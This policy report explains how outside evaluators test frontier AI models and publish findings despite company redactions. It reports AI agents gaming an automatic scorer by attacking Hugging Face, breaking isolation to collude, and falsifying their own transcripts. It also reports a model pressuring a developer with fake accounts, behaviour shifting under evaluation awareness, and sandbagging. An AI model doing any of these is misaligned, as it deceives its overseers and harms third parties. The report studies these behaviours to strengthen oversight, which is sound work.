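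Finally, the evaluator states its confidence and the gaps in its evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a quick test before release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR said it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Officials can therefore see that the conclusion is a judgement that the test scores alone would not support.

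The statement of gaps should also cover the period examined and the evidence that readers cannot see. METR gave the dates of its pilot assessment of four companies, February 16 to March 16. In November, it published a table showing which evidence about Anthropic it could and could not discuss.

### How the company affects the evidence

A company can influence a result by choosing which version of a model the evaluator tests. An early snapshot, for example, may be weaker than the finished model. The evaluator can partly check this on release day by running a small set of harmless tasks on the public product and comparing the scores with its earlier ones. A difference too large to be chance would suggest that the company has changed something, and the evaluator should warn readers that its findings may no longer apply. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the versions are the same, since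 two versions can be equally good at programming but respond differently to a forbidden instruction.

Short deadlines push evaluators to use tests they already have, which are the most likely to be too easy for a new model. This was part of METR's difficulty with Mythos 5. Finding no problem in three days is also much weaker evidence than finding none in three months, so reports should give the number of working days and staff as well as the number of tests.

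Documents raise a different problem, because the company knows which ones exist and the evaluator does not. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the supporting evidence about the models' abilities came mainly from an internal survey of 16 staff. The staff may have known the models better than anyone outside the company, but they were assessing their own employer's product, and no outsider could repeat the survey.

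The best protection is for the evaluator to choose the documents. It can ask for an index of all incident reports in a period, pick some at random and request those in full. If the company will not provide an index, the evaluator should at least ask who selected the documents and what search they used.

### How the model affects the evidence

A model's awareness that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, weakens a test only if it changes the model's behaviour.

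cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals go through transcripts of automated behavioural audits. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

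These figures are more useful than a count of how often a model mentions being tested, since they include suspicions the model never wrote down. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that awareness, the model might have behaved worse or much the same.

It is uncertain whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that believes nothing is at stake may therefore behave worse than it would in real use, and tests of it could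 exaggerate the danger.

Even two well-equipped testers can disagree about the cause of an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The first explanation would be good news for officials about the models, while the second would mean that the tests had become less informative.

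Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly affects tests of ability. A model can hide an ability by failing a task, but it cannot fake one it lacks if the evaluator checks the work properly, so a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. For example, if a model fails a test of whether it can help make a pathogen, the evaluator must consider whether it underperformed deliberately.

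To help detect hidden abilities, the evaluator can look for scores that are oddly low compared with the model's results on similar tasks, read its raw reasoning, or briefly retrain it on tasks of the same kind. If a little training produces a large jump, the model may have had the ability all along, although it may instead have learned quickly. Retraining requires deeper access than most evaluators get. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The same section acknowledges that they might have stronger ones than the company believes.

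### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 independent tasks in which it could exceed its permissions, and it never does. A model that fails occasionally could still get through all 300 by luck. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in 300 tasks is (1 − *p*)^300.

To find a 95% upper bound, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

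(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the model failed more than 1% of the time, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures.

Suppose the model recognised 240 of the 300 runs, or 80%, as tests and behaved well for that reason. Those runs provide no evidence about real use, because they would have been clean however the model behaves there. Only 60 informative runs remain, and the bound rises to 3 divided by 60, or 5%. If the company gives the model 100,000 such tasks, there could be up to 5,000 violations, while the original calculation appeared to limit them to 1,000.

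The bound gets worse quickly as the recognised share approaches 100%:

| Runs recognised as tests | Informative runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 80% | 60 | 5% |
| 95% | 15 | 18% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

The last two rows use the full equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few runs. More testing helps only if the model still fails to recognise some of the tests. If it recognised 80% of them, the evaluator would need 1,500 clean runs to get back to a bound of 1%.

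Even the 5% figure depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the 60 unrecognised runs resemble real use. The model may most easily recognise the most dramatic scenarios, which may also be the ones where it is most likely to misbehave. The remaining 60 could then be mostly routine tasks that any model would pass. The second assumption is that the runs are independent. If the evaluator ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations. The bound would then be about 10%, even before excluding the runs in which the model recognised the test.

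The evaluator rarely knows the 80% figure because it combines two quantities that are hard to measure. The first is how often the model recognised a test. The model's written reasoning reveals only some of those cases, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Internal signals reveal more, but most outside evaluators cannot see them, and the instruments for reading them are imperfect. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

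The second is what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real. Nobody can observe this directly for a run that has already happened. Researchers can suppress the signals of test recognition and run the task again, as Anthropic has done, but this may disturb the model's other behaviour. They can also compare test results with logs of real use, but real users may seldom create the dangerous situation being tested.

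It would therefore be wrong to put the 43% for Mythos 5.2 straight into the calculation, which would leave 171 informative runs and a bound of about 1.8% that looks more precise than it is. Anthropic measured the 43% on its own audits, and the figure shows that awareness affected a choice, but not that the model would otherwise have failed. An evaluator could more honestly publish a table like the one above, state which rows it considers plausible and explain why. An official deciding whether to let a model run a payments system could then see whether the decision depends on a number that nobody knows.

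### METR's review of October 20

Anthropic's August report presents its case on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer does not want, in eight numbered claims. Some concern the models' abilities, some their aims, and some whether safeguards would limit the harm. The numbering makes it easier for a reviewer to accept one claim and reject another.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which aims to give a model the values its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out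 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review's judgement of "low" depends on the models' limited ability, which an official who stops at that word could easily miss. Such a judgement becomes less reliable with each more capable model, and in June METR was already unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability using its hardest tasks. A judgement based on good evidence about the models' aims might have carried over to their successors, but this one doesn't, so each new model needs a new assessment. The official should ask what evidence would replace limited ability once the models are no longer limited.

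Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but they did not run new tests or check the underlying records. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had criticised earlier reports from Anthropic in similar terms. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and mainly objected that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Three reviews in eight months accepted that risk was low but found important weaknesses in the argument for it. Officials should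 record METR's judgement of the risk separately from its judgement of the argument, because a company can be right about its current model for reasons that will not hold for the next one.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident gave outsiders a rare chance to study harmful behaviour that had already happened, instead of trying to provoke it in a test. In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the agents then attacked Hugging Face.

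*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

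They saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The main findings were:

- OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.
- Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have this flaw.
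- The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat it. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.
- An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for about 5%.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and where agents explained their interest in tampering, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer and did not mention people.

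The last finding is a problem for any evaluator who relies on transcripts, because the model under investigation had altered some of the evidence. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. An evaluator should therefore ask for a second record that the model could not reach, such as network logs from a separate system, and compare it with the transcripts.

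The investigation also shows how much a company's selection of records can matter. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find the agents that took part and miss those that refused or did something else. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back twice. On the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report.

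They checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Other evaluators could easily repeat this check, because it needs only two sets of records that ought to match. It tests the company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

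Some limits were more serious. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They could read what it had done but could not test whether it would do the same with different instructions or a different task. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have misled them. Another developer's model could have analysed a sample of the transcripts as a check, if OpenAI had allowed one onto its premises.

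OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed in advance on a scope that excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Officials would probably want answers to all three questions before deciding whether a similar incident was likely. The published findings provide a fairly detailed account of what the agents did in one week of July, but much less evidence about what OpenAI's models will do next.

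Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but their disclosure shows that a company can affect the wording of a report without asking for a change.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* was also published on August 26. It describes the main model as an internal prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, and says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. According to Fortune (2026), the report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so officials should not treat the two documents as confirming each other.

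### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can help establish which version of a model the company supplied. An evaluator usually sends questions to the company's computers and receives text, which doesn't prove which model wrote it. The company could give the evaluator one model and its customers another, either deliberately or because a routing system sent some questions to a cheaper model.

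Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that could let a company keep its model secret while showing an evaluator that customers receive the model the evaluator tested. The company first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

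*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, but that each chip does roughly 72 times less work than in ordinary use, and 94 times less under the heaviest load tested. One high-end chip handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

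Those figures are manageable for an evaluator with 300 short test questions. The proofs would total less than six gigabytes, and an ordinary server could check them in about an hour and a half. Long tasks are harder because one chip, at 110 tokens a second, would need about two and a half hours for a run of a million tokens, and many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were several times longer.

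Checking answers at random would reduce the number of proofs needed. If a company had used a different model for 10% of its answers and the evaluator demanded proofs for 30 answers chosen at random, the chance of missing every substitution would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. This works only if the company cannot predict which answers the evaluator will pick and can reproduce the original calculations exactly.

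Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees or require more trust. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that existing full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per question even for models with billions of parameters, and propose checking samples of the calculation instead. *TOPLOC*, a paper on verifying models run by other companies, describes a method in which the system records small fingerprints of its internal calculations as it writes. Someone else can later use these to detect a changed model or prompt with a fraction of the original computation. But the checker needs a copy of the model, so the method suits open models better than a company's secret ones.

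FlashProve also needs more scrutiny before officials rely on it. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. But they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so experts still have to compare them by hand.

A valid proof identifies the weights that produced an answer. It does not show that the company uses the same model internally, or that the model would have answered the same way if it had not recognised a test. Meanwhile, evaluators can take the much simpler step of asking the company, on the first day of testing, for a hash of the weights file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). An auditor with access to the company's systems could later check whether the model in service has the same hash.

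## Publishing findings when the company can redact them

Before an evaluator publishes its findings, the company usually reads the draft and removes what it considers too sensitive. Some of these redactions are hard to dispute. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards or a description of an unfixed gap in the company's monitoring would help criminals. Transcripts can contain customers' private conversations, and interview notes can identify an employee who criticised a manager.

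Redactions to protect commercial secrets are more disputed. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. But the facts competitors most want are often those that show how fast a company's models are improving, and officials need those facts too.

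When a company redacts an evaluator's data, readers who distrust a result cannot redo the calculation. They can only judge whether the evaluator is competent and free to disagree with the company. An evaluator's free tokens and its friendships with company staff therefore matter more when a report is heavily redacted. Cotra argued in September 2026 that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Six weeks later METR, Cotra's employer, published a report whose readers must take much of its reasoning on trust.

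### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In its assessment of November 5, 2026, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI makes it quicker to build better AI, systems may gain dangerous abilities before companies and governments are prepared.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's methods. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. It also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI,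 or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) The full report is about 100 pages long.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
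|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when METR includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is probably the better guide to real progress. The best models also already score close to the maximum on the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

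METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. With an 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the pace has doubled, or 1.24 times if it has risen only 1.3-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

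Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, simplified METR's finding to say that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the improvement extends to less clearly defined work.

### What Anthropic removed

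Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that the company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This aim serves both commercial and safety interests, since Anthropic has called on the whole industry to slow down and would not want to give its rivals a faster method. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction, because either could explain it.

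METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss lists several items that, according to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe publicly:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, which is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

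The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. They matter least for the doubling, because the published benchmark trend gives nearly the same number. The 80% share is harder to check, since METR did not publish separate figures for each stage of training. Whether the acceleration will continue is hardest to check. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Officials probably care most about this question, because the answer affects how long they have to prepare.

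Mowshowitz also infers that METR's hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. The redacted evidence could be the most informative available without all supporting the same conclusion.

Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company has seen everything METR saw and broadly agrees with its conclusions. This agreement is some evidence for the conclusions, but it would be stronger if the finding were embarrassing, because investors and customers may be glad to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

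Anthropic also limited the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Officials know about the change because METR disclosed it.

METR also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. This is a reasonable safeguard, but because so much of the evidence is missing, readers have to trust the colleague's review as well.

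### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

On the same day, METR published its review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets such a threshold below the point of serious danger to give itself time to respond. An official who hears only that the risk was low would miss the more urgent finding that the models may already have crossed the threshold.

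*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page report, says Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

METR could compare the public report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes an important difference between them. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

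The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out the company's own doubt, and with uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. Cotra, who was not on METR's team, later concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Officials should ask Anthropic whether it agrees and, if so, what its policy requires.

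In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The survey covered 16 people, so one answer was about 6% of the total. A reader who saw only the summary would have struggled to notice the error. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Evaluators should ask for both every time, because comparing them shows whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one.

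### METR's rules on disclosing redactions

METR explained its approach to transparency in an October 14, 2026 post on risk assessment. Under that approach, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the assessment of its research, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

Without the right to mention redactions, an evaluator might have to publish a report that looks complete when the company has removed the main evidence. The right to say whether the redactions matter is just as useful, because readers can't see whether a blacked-out passage hides a name or a result. If METR uses both rights, readers can tell whether they can rely on the published argument or have to trust METR.

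METR has become more systematic about disclosing redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed in an online discussion what METR had redacted from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected the conclusions. METR's report on its pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026 opened with a standard statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed even the minor changes they had made after feedback from Anthropic.

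The November statement was much less comfortable for the company. METR's willingness to publish it makes the earlier, more reassuring statements easier to believe, because readers now know that METR will report heavy redaction. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to describe a borderline redaction as unimportant, and readers cannot check that description.

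The two rights also don't cover evidence that a company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report still relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The public may therefore not have seen the evidence behind a report even if the company made no redactions.

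### A procedure for redaction

The evaluator and the company should agree on the grounds for redaction before work begins, while neither knows which findings will be unwelcome. Each ground should be a harm that publication could cause, such as helping an attacker get past a safeguard or letting a competitor copy a training method. Embarrassment and falling share prices should not count. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, which covered nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. The agreed categories in its October 15 terms are an improvement.

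It also helps if the evaluator writes the complete report before cutting anything, so that a full text exists if someone later challenges the cuts. METR did something similar in its pilot. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, by backlist, quotes METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could then approve non-public evidence for release.

The company's review needs a deadline, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes, so that managers cannot delay a report until after a release. METR published a week after finishing its work at Anthropic on October 29, so delay was not a serious problem in this case. Redactions should also expire. A description of a security hole becomes much safer to publish once engineers have fixed the hole, and a training method loses commercial value as competitors catch up. The parties could agree to review commercial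 redactions after 12 months, while keeping private information about customers confidential. White wrote that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off between secrecy and verification, but gave no date for releasing anything.

A public log should give each redaction's place in the report, its approximate length, the reason for it and whether it affects a conclusion. METR's table is a partial version of such a log, since METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Bot Mutiny and White report only one general reason from Anthropic for the redactions, so readers can't tell whether it applies equally well to each one. The log should also record any question the company withdrew, such as the check on Anthropic's computing power.

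Redactions are harder to describe than to list, and METR found that it could not clearly describe some of them without revealing sensitive information. An evaluator can often replace an exact figure with a range, or say whether the hidden evidence made the problem look better or worse. Better still, it can give one conclusion based on the published evidence and another based on everything it saw. By comparing them, readers can judge how much the redactions matter and how much they are taking on trust. METR did much the same in its May review, when it said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's original report.

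An independent appeal would protect both sides when they disagree about a redaction. Anthropic had a unilateral right to redact METR's assessment, with no such appeal, so METR could only tell readers what had happened. A better contract would name an arbitrator with the right technical background and no stake in either organisation. The arbitrator would read the disputed passages and decide within a few days whether to restore them, uphold the redaction or approve a less revealing version. METR would also have less reason to worry about losing access, because it could go to the arbitrator instead of criticising the company publicly.

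Finally, someone with authority over the company should receive the full text in confidence. The company's directors can question the managers who chose the redactions, but they also have a duty to the company, so an official should see the text too. In the METR case, the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons had to ask for it. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27, asking for the full report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction.

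White refused on the day of the deadline, justifying all the redactions on the single ground that they covered commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. In the letter, White also praised Anthropic's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, but did not say that the institute had received the full report. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

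Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the British committee, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. That copy would help Anthropic's competitors only if it leaked, so the company would need a better reason than it has given so far to refuse again.

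## Bringing findings to officials

Byrne's committee learned of METR's November assessment from the public version and then had to ask Anthropic for the missing parts. Other officials may hear of a finding earlier, in more detail, or in a form they can act on, depending largely on which channel the evaluator uses.

### Six channels

| Channel | Who hears the finding | What they can do with it | What can distort it |
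|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone, including legislators, journalists and rival companies | Question the company; cite the finding in a bill or a purchasing decision | Redactions; headlines that drop the conditions |
| Private briefing | A few officials and their advisers | Ask follow-up questions; contact the company before a release | Poor memory; no outside expert to object |
| Classified channel | People with security clearance | Combine the finding with intelligence about attackers | Secrecy that keeps most experts from checking it |
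| Testimony | A legislative committee, and usually the public | Put the finding on the record; demand documents | Short answers; parties that pick witnesses who agree with them |
| Contracted work | The agency that pays | Use the result in its own guidance or enforcement | A narrow question; the hope of another contract |
| Formal evidence under a law | A regulator or a court | Investigate, fine a company or restrict a model | Legal definitions that miss the problem |

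A public report is the only one of these that lets any expert check the evaluator's work, but it takes weeks to write and the company may redact it. An evaluator that finds a severe danger days before a release should brief officials first, if its contract allows, and publish later. In a briefing, officials can also ask about things a report may not cover, such as whether the danger affects a system their department uses.

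Officials may remember a briefing's conclusion but forget the conditions attached to it. The evaluator can guard against this by giving every official the same one-page summary, listing the model's version, the date, the main finding, the evaluator's confidence in that finding, and the evidence the evaluator lacked.

A classified channel is useful when the danger depends on a secret, such as which power-grid weaknesses a foreign state already knows about. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security refers to a reserve of "top non-governmental experts", which could bring evaluators into such work. But Americans who have had access to classified information generally need government review before publishing anything related to it, so an evaluator should keep its cleared staff apart from the team that writes its public reports.

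Legislators can follow up testimony by demanding documents. A congressional committee can subpoena a company, and a House of Commons committee can order one to produce papers. The Commons committee has no reliable way to punish a refusal, so Byrne's request to Anthropic relies mainly on public pressure. Committees in the US House of Representatives ask witnesses from outside government to disclose certain federal and foreign government funding. That rule doesn't cover free tokens from an AI company, but a witness should disclose them anyway.

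Some organisations advise agencies under contract, as METR does for the European AI Office. The agency can ask for exactly what it needs, but an agency that wants reassurance can ask a question that is sure to produce it. Evaluators should therefore seek the right to publish the question along with the answer. Fellows whom a non-profit pays to work in government can also pass on findings, but this funding creates conflicts of interest.

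Formal evidence can have the greatest effect because a law sets out what the recipient may do next. Companies usually provide this evidence. California's frontier AI law, for instance, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents under the law, so an evaluator could do so if its confidentiality agreement permits.

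### Where advice becomes lobbying

An evaluator informs officials when it explains what it found, how sure it is and what different choices might lead to, but it lobbies when it urges them to support or oppose a particular bill. American tax law makes a similar distinction. A charity engages in direct lobbying if it contacts a legislator about specific legislation and takes a position on it. A study may reach a conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Technical advice that a committee has requested in writing doesn't count either.

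Charities may do some lobbying. Under an optional spending test, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its work in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. For an evaluator that spends $14 million a year, the limit is $850,000. Few evaluators are likely to reach their limit.

An evaluator can stay within the legal limit and still have a stake in what it asks for. The tax rules cover legislation, so it could press the White House to make outside testing compulsory without using any of its $850,000 allowance, even though this would create demand for its own services. Separate rules might require its staff to register as lobbyists.

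Many of the people who argue for outside review have a similar interest. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, calls for minimum qualifications for assessors in *Schellman CEO*. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support a bill that would require independent verification, and they name METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the groups with the necessary expertise. They may all be right about the policy, but an official should not treat METR's support for such a bill as a test result.

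AI companies lobby too, with far more money. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week in June that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint's proposals included writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Legislators who lack technical staff may find a finished proposal hard to resist, and an evaluator can help by explaining which risks it would not cover.

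The safest practice is to keep findings and policy positions in separate documents, ideally written by different people. Each policy document should state on its first page how the organisation would benefit from the policy. The organisation should also offer the same briefing to a bill's opponents, who are most likely to notice if its findings start to resemble a campaign.

### Executive Order 14409

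In the United States, an evaluator that wants to brief the federal government faces a system that is voluntary and partly secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following process:

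1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
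4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer only three days. They come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

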